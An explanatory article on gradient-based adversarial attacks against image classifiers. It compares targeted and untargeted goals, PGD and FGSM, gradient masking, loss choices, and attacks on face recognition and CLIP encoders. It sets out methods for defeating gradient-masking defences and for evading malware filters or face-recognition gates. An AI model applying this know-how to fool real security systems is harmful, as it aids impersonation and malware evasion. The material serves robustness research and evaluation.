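# Targeted and untargeted gradient-based attacks on classifiers, and why targeted attacks defeat some gradient-masking defences

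## Classifiers, logits and attacks that follow a gradient

An image classifier is a trained program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. Someone who can read the program's weights can work out small changes to a picture's pixels that make it assign a wrong label, although a person would still read the picture correctly. The attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. Targeted attacks sound harder, and any that succeeds is also a successful untargeted attack, so a defence that stops untargeted attacks ought to stop targeted ones too.

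It does not always work out that way. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to read handwritten digits with defensive distillation, a training method that leaves a network extremely sure of its answers. They then attacked it twice. In the first attack they computed which pixel changes would make the network less sure of the true digit. The slopes they needed had vanished, "so the examples are not perturbed at all". In the second they asked for the next digit up, so that a 3 should become a 4 and a 9 a 0. Now the slopes were there, and the defended network made mistakes much as undefended ones did. (They counted lost accuracy, which shows that the network stopped reading the digits correctly but not how often it landed on the digit they had asked for.)

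Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, found the same thing using only two of the ten digits. With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so targeted and untargeted attacks have the same goal, and they had expected the two to behave alike. The untargeted attack still mostly failed on the distilled network, while the targeted one still worked. Since the goal is the same, the difference must come from the quantity whose gradient each attack follows.

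### From pixels to a label

The network receives a picture as a list of numbers $x$. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels gives 784 of them, each between 0 and 1. For each class $k$ the network puts out a raw score, the logit $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The label is the class with the highest probability. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so this is also the class with the highest logit. If three classes have logits 5, 2 and 1, their probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and the label is class 1.

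Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Standard frameworks rely on this when they subtract the largest logit from all of them before exponentiating, because $e^{z}$ is too large for a 32-bit number once $z$ passes about 88 (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, 2026). Multiplying the logits, however, changes the probabilities even when the label stays the same. For example, multiplying logits of 5, 2 and 1 by 10 brings the first probability to within about $10^{-13}$ of 1.

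A loss is a single number for how badly these probabilities fit a stated label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that label. For a stated label $c$:

$$L(x,c) = -\log q_c = -z_c + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

In the example, the cross-entropy is 0.066 for class 1 and 3.07 for class 2. It can be computed for any class, whether or not that class is the true label. Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss for the true label over many pictures, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture.

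### The input gradient as a product

To know which way to adjust it, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This is a list of slopes, one per pixel, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter. The chain rule of calculus splits every slope into two factors:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \sum_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}$$

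The first factor is the gradient of the loss at the logits, or how much the loss changes with each logit. The second is how much each logit changes with the pixel, which is given by the network's own derivatives. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, starts at the loss and works back to the pixels, multiplying derivatives along the way.

For softmax with cross-entropy the first factor has a short exact form, which Katzir and Elovici derive in an appendix and which holds for any network architecture:

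$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = q_k - p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is 1 for the stated label and 0 for every other class. With logits 5, 2 and 1 and stated label 1, the three entries are −0.064, 0.047 and 0.017. Suppose brightening one pixel lowers the first logit at a rate of 2, raises the second at a rate of 3 and does not change the third. The slope of the loss for that pixel is (−0.064)(−2) + (0.047)(3), or about 0.27, so brightening it raises the loss.

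The label affects only the first factor in this calculation. The second factor depends on the weights and the image, so it stays the same whichever label the attacker uses in the loss.

If every entry of the first factor is zero, the whole input gradient is zero, however strongly the logits respond to the pixels. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports an example in classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The researchers ran a standard iterative attack on 500 marked and 500 unmarked bubbles that their classifiers read correctly. On the ResNet-20 network, the input gradient was exactly 0.0 at the first step for all 1,000 images. The network's average confidence, to four decimals, was 1 for the right class and 0 for the other, the limits of softmax's range. The researchers traced the zero to rounding in the computer's arithmetic at the final softmax layer,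 from which it spreads back through every earlier layer to the pixels. A linear support vector machine, the simplest model in the test, never gave a zero gradient on these bubbles.

### What the attacker may do

An adversarial example is a misclassified input $x'$ that lies close to a correctly classified input $x$. The attacker must keep the distance between $x$ and $x'$ within a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, measured by a stated norm. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so a budget of 0.3 lets every pixel change by up to 0.3. The $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

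The two norms can rank the same changes differently. Switching one pixel from black to white has size 1 under both norms. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.3 has size 0.3 under $L_\infty$ and 8.4 under $L_2$. Carlini and Wagner (2016) build attacks for both norms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and concede that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

White-box access means that the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its weights, and so can compute the gradients above. Carlini and Wagner call this assumption conservative and realistic, because an attacker who can only query a network can train a substitute on its outputs, attack the substitute, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the original network.

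### FGSM, TGSM and PGD

The simplest gradient attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the true label and $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The attack moves every pixel by the full budget $\epsilon$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative, to increase the loss for the true label.

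They explain why such small changes do so much damage by considering a weighted sum of $n$ inputs whose weights have average size $m$. Changing each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though the largest change to any one input stays the same. With 784 pixels, weights of average size 0.1 and a budget of $\epsilon = 0.25$, the shift is 19.6, which would overwhelm the gaps between logits in the example above. With the same budget, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier of handwritten digits to 99.9%.

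The targeted gradient sign method, TGSM, changes two symbols:

$$x' = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,t)\big)$$

The label in the loss is now the attacker's target class $t$, and the minus sign makes the loss for that label fall. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) presents both methods, using either a random class or the class with the lowest predicted probability as $t$.

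One big step trusts the gradient at the starting picture for the whole distance, and in a deep network the slopes change along the way. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{(n+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(n)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(n)},y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is a fraction of the budget. The projection $\Pi$ brings the result back within the budget, which under $L_\infty$ means clipping each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. A targeted PGD attack replaces $y$ with $t$ and the plus sign with a minus sign.

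Taking several gradient steps makes the attack stronger. On an undefended classifier of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Kurakin and colleagues aimed at the least likely class with a budget of 16 brightness levels out of 255. The network still classified 29.5% of images correctly after a one-step attack, but only 0.7% after the iterated version. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added random starting points within the budget. For each of several images, they ran PGD from 100,000 such points, and the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that other attacks using only gradients would rarely do much better.

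All three update rules use only the sign of the gradient, not its size. A slope of $10^{-30}$ moves a pixel as far as a slope of 10, so a small gradient doesn't weaken these attacks as long as the computer stores it with the right sign. If the slope is exactly zero, its sign is also zero and the pixel doesn't move. A 32-bit number cannot hold a positive value much below $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores anything smaller as zero, which is called underflow. When all the slopes are zero, FGSM returns the original picture, as it did with the distilled digits. The random start in PGD still changes the picture, but later steps change nothing wherever the gradient is zero.

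### Robust accuracy and gradient masking

Researchers usually report the outcome of an attack as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under that attack. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, measures it in the customary way, running 20 steps of PGD from each of three random starting points (random restarts) and counting the worst result for each image.

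Accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The attack proves a weakness on every image it breaks, but it may miss weaknesses that another attack, or the same attack with different settings, would find. Mądry and colleagues reported that their best digit classifier kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, brought the same network down to 88.21% just by tuning PGD's settings.

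The error in that case was about a point, but it can be far larger under gradient masking. A model masks its gradients when it gives attacks no useful gradient even though adversarial examples still exist within the budget. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. Take an ordinary, vulnerable network $g$ and put a staircase in front of it that rounds each pixel up to the next multiple of 1/255:

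$$f(x) = g(h(x)), \qquad h(x) = \frac{\lceil 255x \rceil}{255}$$

Rounding maps pixel values of 0.5000 and 0.5001 to the same value, 128/255. Because a tiny change in the input usually has no effect on the output, the gradient of $f$ is zero almost everywhere, and a gradient attack on $f$ makes no progress. The network otherwise works as before, apart from the coarser pixels, and a change of 0.1 spans about 25 rounding steps, so it reaches $g$ almost unchanged. An attacker can therefore remove the rounding, compute a perturbation on $g$ and apply it to $f$, which will be about as easy to fool as any undefended network.

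In this example, the staircase makes the second factor of the gradient, the derivative of the logits with respect to the input, zero, so using a different label in the loss would not make the gradient nonzero. In the ballot classifiers, the zero arose at the softmax layer. Masking has other causes, such as randomness in the defence.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has a much harder case to make than an attacker, because the defender must show that no attack can succeed, while the attacker needs only one that works. They examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those completely and the seventh in part, within the limits on the attacker specified for each defence.

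The distilled digit classifier had the same weakness. Ross and Doshi-Velez also tested it on pictures that they had perturbed with gradients from other networks. These gradients did change the pixels, and the classifier lost its apparent robustness to the untargeted attack.

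## What a targeted and an untargeted attacker each want

An attack can fail to find an adversarial example that exists, as happened with the distilled digit classifier. The attacker's goal determines which labels count as success, regardless of the attack method.

### The two goals

An untargeted attacker only wants the classifier to stop giving the true label. Someone who disguises a malicious program, for example, wants the malware filter to let it through. Carlini and Wagner point out that slight edits defeat the filter's purpose if they get the program classified as benign while keeping it malicious. To protect privacy, *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) presents a way of altering photographs so that face recognition no longer links them to the person shown, and it doesn't matter whose name comes up instead.

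An impostor at a face-recognition gate has a targeted goal. The system has to mistake the impostor for one particular person who is allowed in, because being mistaken for another stranger wouldn't help.

To state both exactly, let $C(x)$ be the label that the network gives to a picture $x$ with true label $y$. An untargeted attacker looks for a picture $x'$ within the perturbation budget for which $C(x') \neq y$. A targeted attacker first picks a class $t \neq y$ and then looks for an $x'$ within the budget for which $C(x') = t$. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) covers both with a set $\mathcal{T}$ of labels that the attacker accepts:

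$$C(x') \in \mathcal{T}, \qquad \mathcal{T} = \mathcal{Y}\setminus\{y\} \ \text{(untargeted)} \quad \text{or} \quad \mathcal{T} = \{t\} \ \text{(targeted)}$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is the full list of classes. For handwritten digits, the untargeted attacker accepts nine labels and the targeted attacker one.

Listing the labels an attacker would accept can show that a goal is targeted. Suppose a malware filter also names the family of each malicious program it catches. The attacker gains nothing if the filter labels a worm as a trojan, because it still blocks the program. The attacker will accept only the label "benign", so evading this filter is a targeted goal.

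### What follows from the definitions

Every targeted success is also an untargeted success: if $C(x') = t$ and $t \neq y$, then $C(x') \neq y$.

Now suppose that an untargeted success exists, so that some $x'$ within the budget has $C(x') \neq y$. The network gives every picture exactly one label from the list, so $C(x')$ is one of the wrong classes, and $x'$ is a targeted success for that class. An untargeted success therefore exists exactly when a targeted success exists for at least one wrong class. The same holds for distances. If $d_t(x)$ is the size of the smallest change that gives $x$ the label $t$, the smallest change that gives it any wrong label is

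$$d(x) = \min_{t \neq y} d_t(x)$$

Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a shortcut for running a targeted attack towards each wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input.

A defence that withstands every untargeted attack also withstands every targeted attack, because if the classifier gives no picture within the budget a wrong label, it gives none the target label $t$. A defence that withstands targeted attacks also withstands untargeted ones only if it holds for every wrong class as the target, and a test that tries one target per picture cannot establish that.

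Suppose a change of 0.1 is enough to make a network classify a 4 as a 9, every other wrong digit needs a change of at least 0.3, and the attacker's limit is 0.2. A targeted attacker can then succeed only if the target is 9. If every picture has exactly one wrong class within the limit, an attacker who picks targets at random succeeds on about one picture in nine, while an untargeted attacker can succeed on all of them. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, random targets would work on about one picture in 999. A tester who used them would report a robust accuracy of about 99.9% for a network that an untargeted attacker could defeat on every picture.

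An attack that can produce targeted examples is stronger than one that cannot, but a defence that resists only targeted attacks, for instance with random targets, is weaker than one that resists untargeted attacks. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) makes this distinction about a defence whose designers had tried to show robustness only to targeted attacks. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), papers proposing attacks usually run them targeted as a result, while papers proposing defences usually test them against untargeted attacks, so each reports on its harder task.

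### Easy and hard targets

Some target classes are harder to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner report three versions of each attack. In the average case, they pick the target at random from the wrong classes. In the best case for the attacker, they attack every wrong class and keep the result that needed the smallest change. In the worst case, they keep the one that needed the largest. If the attack always found the smallest possible change, the best-case change would have size $d(x)$, the untargeted distance. Among handwritten digits, turning a 7 into a 6 was one of the few attacks that made a visible change.

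For ImageNet they report an untargeted attack, an average target and the class that the network thinks least likely. They used 1,000 photographs that Inception v3, an undefended network, had classified correctly:

| | Untargeted | Average target | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean $L_2$ change, Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| Success of the one-step attack | 100% | 2% | 0% |
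| Success of the iterated attack | 100% | 99% | 98% |

Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every photograph in all three columns. An average target took three times as much change as the untargeted attack, and the least likely class took about seven times as much. The average target was expected to take more, since the untargeted result is the minimum over targets and an average cannot be smaller than a minimum.

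However, all of these changes are tiny. Inception v3 takes in 268,203 numbers per photograph. Even the $L_2$ change of 2.22 needed for the hardest kind of target would shift each number by only about one brightness level out of 255 if spread evenly, and a change of 0.32 would shift each by about a sixth of a level.

The one-step results were poor because the method is weak. Carlini and Wagner let the one-step attack use any step length, and recorded a failure only if no length produced the target label. It still failed on 98% of photographs with an average target, while taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient each time succeeded on 99%. The target class was nearby, but a single straight line rarely reached it. An untargeted attacker can succeed by reaching any class other than the true one, so a single line is usually enough.

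Those figures date from 2016. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) measured the gap again in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, using photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and images made by ten AI generators. They recorded the mean squared error at which an iterated attack succeeded on 90% of images. On the most robust of their networks, an average target needed 2.2 to 3.9 times the error of an untargeted attack, or about 1.5 to 2 times the $L_2$ change. The hardest target needed about 1.7 to 2.5 times the $L_2$ change. These ratios are smaller than the 2016 ones, perhaps because the new datasets had 10 to 30 classes and a random target among 1,000 classes is likely to be farther away, though the networks and attacks differed too.

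The gap also tended to narrow as images got larger. For the seeds, the ratio of errors fell from 3.82 at 64 by 64 pixels to 2.25 at 400 by 400. For the AI-generated images it fell at first and then rose to 3.90, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute to numerical noise in very small perturbations.

They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the relative increase in perturbation size needed to reach a target class vanishes as the number of pixels grows. In a space with many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any region that fills at least half the space. A target class fills less than half, so the proof first widens its region by a fixed radius to make it fill half. For a given mean squared error, the $L_2$ distance the attacker can move grows with the number of pixels while this radius stays the same, so the radius becomes negligible by comparison. The proof assumes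 that each class fills at least a fixed share of the space and that real images are spread fairly evenly through it. The second assumption does not fit their measurements, in which the volume that each class of images occupies shrinks at least exponentially with the number of pixels, so the evidence for a narrowing gap comes from the experiments.

### The goal and the loss

The attacker's goal determines which results count as successes, while the loss is the quantity whose gradient the attack follows. An attacker can use any goal with any loss.

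Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, used a targeted loss for an untargeted goal on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. They built perturbations that lowered the loss for the least likely class, then counted how many photographs the network still classified correctly. The attack made the network misclassify most photographs at fairly small budgets, whereas the same iterated procedure with the untargeted loss stopped improving once the budget passed 48 brightness levels. Ross and Doshi-Velez likewise aimed at the next digit up and measured the drop in accuracy.

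An attacker with a targeted goal could also use an untargeted loss, but this makes little sense because the loss does not move the picture towards $t$ rather than another wrong class.

The common remark that untargeted attacks are weaker can mean two things. One is that the untargeted goal demands less, which is always true, by the one-line proof above. This is what Carlini and Wagner mean when they call untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful". The other is that attacks using an untargeted loss find fewer adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner allude to this in a footnote, where they say untargeted attacks are more efficient but often less accurate than trying each target. Whether this is true depends on the network and the loss. The one-step untargeted attack succeeded every time on the undefended Inception v3 but left the pictures unchanged on the distilled digit classifier.

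A defence that withstands an untargeted attack may still fail against a targeted one. Ruling this out would require showing that no picture within the budget has a wrong label, but the test showed only that one procedure, using one loss, did not find such a picture. A targeted loss has a different gradient and may lead to a picture that the untargeted loss missed, which would then satisfy both goals. Tramèr and colleagues, who broke thirteen published defences, report that targeted attacks were sometimes easier to formulate than untargeted ones.

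### When a wrong label means little

The two goals are identical when there are only two classes, as in Katzir and Elovici's two-digit experiment or a malware filter whose only verdicts are "malicious" and "benign". The best, average and worst cases then give the same number.

When a classifier has many classes, some wrong labels are close to the right one. Kurakin and colleagues note that attacks on ImageNet can produce "uninteresting misclassifications", such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They introduced an attack that targets the least likely class to cause more serious errors, such as mistaking a dog for an aeroplane. For a similar reason, Athalye and colleagues use random targets on ImageNet, where labelling a German shepherd as a Doberman may mean little. They use untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in only ten classes.

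As shown above, random targets can miss a serious weakness towards a single class. A tester could instead keep the goal untargeted but remove from $\mathcal{T}$ the classes that a person might reasonably confuse with $y$. The attacker could then still succeed by reaching any of hundreds of classes, each of which would be a real error.

When the network already misclassifies a picture, whether an attack counts as successful depends on the definition of an adversarial example. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compare three definitions, in which the new label must differ from the network's original label, the true label of the original picture, or the true label of the altered picture. For example, the network might already label a photograph of a cat "dog". The formula in *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) compares the new label with the network's original label, so an alteration that makes the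 network correctly answer "cat" counts as a successful attack. If the comparison is with the true label, the unaltered photograph already counts as a success. A targeted attacker who wants "dog" has also succeeded without changing anything.

The definitions agree when the network's original prediction is correct and the change is too small to alter what the picture shows. Many researchers therefore compute success rates only over inputs that the model classifies correctly before the attack. *Antares-Smaug* (2026), a paper on attacks against models that choose among options after reading a text, applies this rule to both targeted and untargeted attacks, so both success rates start at zero. Without the rule, as Carlini and Wagner observe, a classifier with 80% accuracy would have a best-case distance of zero on a fifth of its inputs. Robust accuracy, by contrast, counts inputs that were misclassified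 before the attack as failures. If a network classifies 90% of pictures correctly and an untargeted attack succeeds on half of those, its robust accuracy is 45%.

### No answer, or two answers

The equivalence between an untargeted success and a targeted success for some class depends on the network always giving exactly one label from the list. Some systems may also decline to answer. If a refusal counts as an untargeted success, an untargeted attack can succeed even when the attacker cannot make the system output any wrong class.

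Whether a refusal should count as a successful attack depends on what the attacker wants. *Phantom* (2026), a method for protecting photographs against face-swapping, describes attacks that hide a person's identity as making the system see "an unknown or incorrect person", so a refusal achieves the aim of these attacks. For a defence built to reject suspicious inputs, a refusal means the defence has worked. Such a defence could score perfectly by rejecting everything, so a tester also has to measure how often it rejects ordinary inputs.

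Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defence of this kind that rejects a picture if its logits differ too much from those of a noisy copy. Many standard attacks produced pictures that were either more or less sensitive to noise than ordinary ones. The researchers instead chose an unaltered picture from another class as a target and changed the input until its logits matched that picture's, even though their goal was untargeted. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 17%, and to 0% once they also averaged over the random noise.

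Face recognition can also match one photograph to two people. A typical system turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and decides that two photographs show the same person if their embeddings are closer than a set threshold. An attacker's altered photograph may be close enough to match both the attacker and the victim. The targeted attack, called impersonation in this field, has then succeeded, but the untargeted attack, called dodging, has failed.

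Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, found that photographs altered to impersonate a victim often still match the attacker when the attacker cannot see the system's weights. They computed impersonation attacks on one network and tested them on two others. On average 25.6% of the photographs passed for the victim, but only 2.2% on one network and 18.2% on the other stopped matching the attacker. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* notes that this matters for privacy, because an adversary who checks the two closest matches instead of one may still find the original person. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) addresses the problem by defining an attack with two separate sets of identities, those to match and those to dodge.

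### Targets without a list of classes

Image-text encoders such as CLIP turn pictures and captions into embeddings and have no built-in list of labels. Training makes a picture's embedding point in nearly the same direction as that of a fitting caption. To attack one of these encoders, researchers choose a target text and alter a picture to raise its similarity to that text. They often cite the higher similarity as evidence of success.

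Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, tested in October 2026 whether an independent model, the ordinary ImageNet classifier ResNet-50, would recognise the target in such pictures. They measured how far the attack raised ResNet-50's logit for the target relative to its other logits, then subtracted the average rise for 16 other random classes. For comparison, pictures blended half and half with real pictures of the target class scored 5.37.

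With a very large budget of 64 brightness levels, attacks on the standard CLIP encoder scored 0.79, and the target was among the judge's five most likely classes for only 1.3% of pictures. Attacks on TeCoA, a version of CLIP trained on adversarial examples, scored 5.24, with the target in the top five for 29%. Yet the similarity to the target text was higher on standard CLIP, 0.49 compared with 0.32. In a separate comparison on standard CLIP, pushing harder with 100 steps of PGD raised the similarity from 0.49 to 0.63, but the judge's score fell from 0.75 to 0.61.

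No encoder's average score reached that of the half-and-half blend. Yang and Zhou leave the three closest results undecided because a repeat measurement of the blend gave 4.65, which all three exceed. Within each encoder trained on adversarial examples, pictures that gained more similarity also tended to gain more on the judge's score (correlations of 0.24 to 0.51), but Yang and Zhou found no such link in standard CLIP.

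A targeted attack on an ordinary classifier succeeds when the target's logit becomes the highest in the attacked network, even if the attack fails on every other model. A similarity score provides no such criterion for success until someone supplies competing captions or a threshold. An attacker who wants to mislead a search engine built on one encoder can define success by that engine's ranking. Any claim that the altered image also matches the target for other models requires a test on those models.

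## The loss functions used for each goal

A gradient attack cannot use the predicted label directly, because the label changes only in jumps. For an untargeted attack, the goal can be written as the 0-1 loss, which is 0 if the network still gives an altered picture its true label and 1 if it gives any other. A very slight change to a pixel almost never changes the label, so the gradient of this loss is zero nearly everywhere. The same is true of a targeted attack's score for reaching one chosen label.

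Attackers follow the gradient of a surrogate for the 0-1 loss. The surrogate varies smoothly with the logits and usually moves in a known direction as the image gets closer to being misclassified. The version of PGD that Gowal and colleagues describe uses the surrogate's gradient to compute each step and the 0-1 loss to select which image to keep. A badly chosen surrogate can therefore cause the attack to miss an adversarial example, but not to count a failure as a success.

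### Cross-entropy with either label

For a stated label $c$, differentiating the cross-entropy, $-z_c + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, with respect to $z_k$ gives the gradient $q_k - p_k$. The first term contributes $-p_k$, which is −1 if $k = c$ and 0 otherwise. The second contributes the probability $q_k$, which is $e^{z_k}$ divided by the sum of all the exponentials.

An untargeted attack follows this gradient for $y$, and a targeted attack follows the one for $t$ with its sign reversed:

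$$\text{untargeted: } \begin{cases} q_y - 1 & k = y \\ q_k & k \neq y \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{targeted: } \begin{cases} 1 - q_t & k = t \\ -q_k & k \neq t \end{cases}$$

In the earlier example, the logits are 5, 2 and 1, and class 1 is the true label. The untargeted attack gives the three logits weights of −0.064, 0.047 and 0.017. A targeted attack towards class 2 gives them weights of −0.936, 0.953 and −0.017. Both attacks lower the true logit, but the targeted attack's weight on it is about fifteen times as large. The targeted attack also lowers the logit for class 3, which the untargeted attack raises.

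A formula from Barron and colleagues shows where the difference in size comes from. They write cross-entropy as a function of a single number, which compares the stated label with all the other classes together:

$$L(x,c) = \log(1 + e^{s}), \qquad s = \log\sum_{j \neq c} e^{z_j} - z_c$$

The slope of $\log(1+e^s)$ with respect to $s$ is $1 - q_c$, one minus the probability of the stated label. The gradient of $s$ is −1 at the stated label, with a total of +1 spread over the other classes in proportion to their probabilities. The gradient of cross-entropy is therefore the gradient of $s$, which has an ordinary size, multiplied by $1 - q_c$. With logits 5, 2 and 1, the multiplier is 0.064 for the true label and 0.953 for class 2. If all three logits are ten times as large, it is about $10^{-13}$ for the true label and almost exactly 1 for class 2.

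When an image has a single label, the gradient at every pixel contains the same multiplier, so the multiplier doesn't affect attacks that use only the gradient's sign until it is small enough for rounding to matter. In semantic segmentation, where the network labels every pixel separately, the multiplier matters much sooner because the attacker adds up one cross-entropy per pixel, each with its own multiplier. Pixels that the network labels confidently and correctly contribute almost nothing to the sum's gradient, while pixels that it already mislabels contribute the most. *TsallisPGD* (2026) reports that PGD with cross-entropy consequently struggles to change the confident pixels and overemphasises the others.

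In a targeted attack the multiplier is $1 - q_t$, which shrinks as the attack succeeds. If the logits have gone from 5, 2 and 1 to 2, 9 and 1, the multiplier for class 2 has dropped from 0.953 to about 0.001. An attacker who only needs to fool this network can stop there, but continuing helps if the picture is meant to fool a different network. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) finds that the lead of the target's logit over the others grows quickly under cross-entropy and then levels off. *S⁴ST* (2024) describes cross-entropy as effective for untargeted attacks and prone to vanishing gradients in targeted ones. This is consistent with the results for the distilled digits, which seem to show the reverse, because the two observations concern different stages of an attack. The untargeted gradient is small at the start, when the true label's probability is close to 1, and the targeted gradient becomes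 small at the end, when the target's probability is close to 1.

### Losses built from the logits

A loss can avoid the multiplier by leaving out softmax and using the logits directly. The simplest such loss raises only the target logit $z_t$. Its gradient with respect to the logits is 1 for the target class and 0 for every other class, however confident the network is. *S⁴ST* credits this loss to Zhao and colleagues and calls it a direct solution to the vanishing gradient. However, the loss ignores the other logits. If brightening a pixel raises the target logit by 1 and the true logit by 2, the attack will brighten the pixel even though this moves the image further from the target label.

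The logit difference $z_t - z_y$ takes the true class into account. Its gradient is +1 at $t$ and −1 at $y$, so the attack would darken that pixel. Once the difference is positive, the true label no longer has the highest logit and the untargeted goal is met, but the targeted goal may not be. For example, if the logits are 5 for the true class, 5.5 for the target and 6 for a third class, the difference is positive but the network predicts the third class. An attacker who needs the label to be $t$ can instead decrease $(\max_{i \neq t} z_i) - z_t$, the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's, until it is negative. *Random Logit Scaling* points out that until the attack succeeds, the highest of those other logits belongs to whichever class the network currently predicts. At first this is normally the true class, so the loss has the same gradient as the logit difference but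 with the opposite sign.

The margin loss puts the wrong class with the highest logit in place of a fixed target:

$$M(x) = \max_{k \neq y} z_k - z_y = \max_{t \neq y}\,(z_t - z_y)$$

The margin loss is the largest difference between another class's logit and the true class's logit. Its gradient with respect to the logits is +1 at the runner-up class, −1 at the true class and 0 elsewhere. As long as the runner-up stays the same, the attack takes the same steps as one that uses the logit difference for that class. Suppose class 1 is the true class and the first step changes the logits from 5, 2 and 1 to 4, 2.4 and 2.6. That step raised class 2 relative to class 1, and the next will raise class 3, which is now the runner-up. So the margin loss is defined by the true label and serves the untargeted goal, but at each step it acts as a targeted loss aimed at the current runner-up.

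The sign of the margin loss also shows whether the network has misclassified the image. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) explains that the loss is negative when the classification is correct and zero or positive when it is wrong, counting a tie as an error. Cross-entropy has no such threshold when there are more than two classes. For example, if the true class has probability 0.40 and nine others share the rest equally, the label is correct and the cross-entropy is 0.92. If the true class has probability 0.45 and one other class has 0.55, the label is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.80.

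An attack can therefore maximise cross-entropy and still fail. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example with two inputs and three classes, whose logits are $z_1 = -x_2$, $z_2 = -x_1$ and $z_3 = x_1$. The attacker starts at (0, −1), where the logits are 1, 0 and 0, and may move a distance of 0.8. The true label is class 1. Changing $x_1$ raises one wrong logit and lowers the other by the same amount, so at the start cross-entropy has no slope in that direction. Within the allowed distance, cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where the logits are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the classifier still predicts class 1. The margin loss is highest where $x_2$ has risen by 0.57 and $x_1$ has either risen or fallen by 0.57. If $x_1$ has risen, the logits are 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, and the classifier predicts class 3. The cross-entropy for class 1 is 0.92 at this point, where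 the attack succeeds, and 0.97 at (0, −0.2), where it fails.

Cross-entropy also succeeds here if the attacker uses it with a target. One step of length 0.8 along the targeted direction for class 3 ends at about (0.69, −0.60), where the logits are 0.60, −0.69 and 0.69. With the margin loss, the attacker also has to choose a class to start with, because the two wrong classes tie at the starting point.

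Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, rewrite the untargeted cross-entropy gradient in a way that shows how it differs from the margin loss. Number the classes by logit, from highest to lowest, with the true class first. For three classes the gradient is

$$\nabla_x L(x,y) = (1 - q_1)\,\nabla_x(z_2 - z_1) + (1 - q_1 - q_2)\,\nabla_x(z_3 - z_2)$$

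The first term is the gradient of the margin loss, scaled down by the multiplier. The second raises the third class's logit relative to the runner-up's, which may not help the attack. With logits 5, 2 and 1, the weights on the two terms are 0.064 and 0.017. As the gap between the second and third logits widens, the second term shrinks relative to the first, and the gradients of the two losses point in nearly the same direction.

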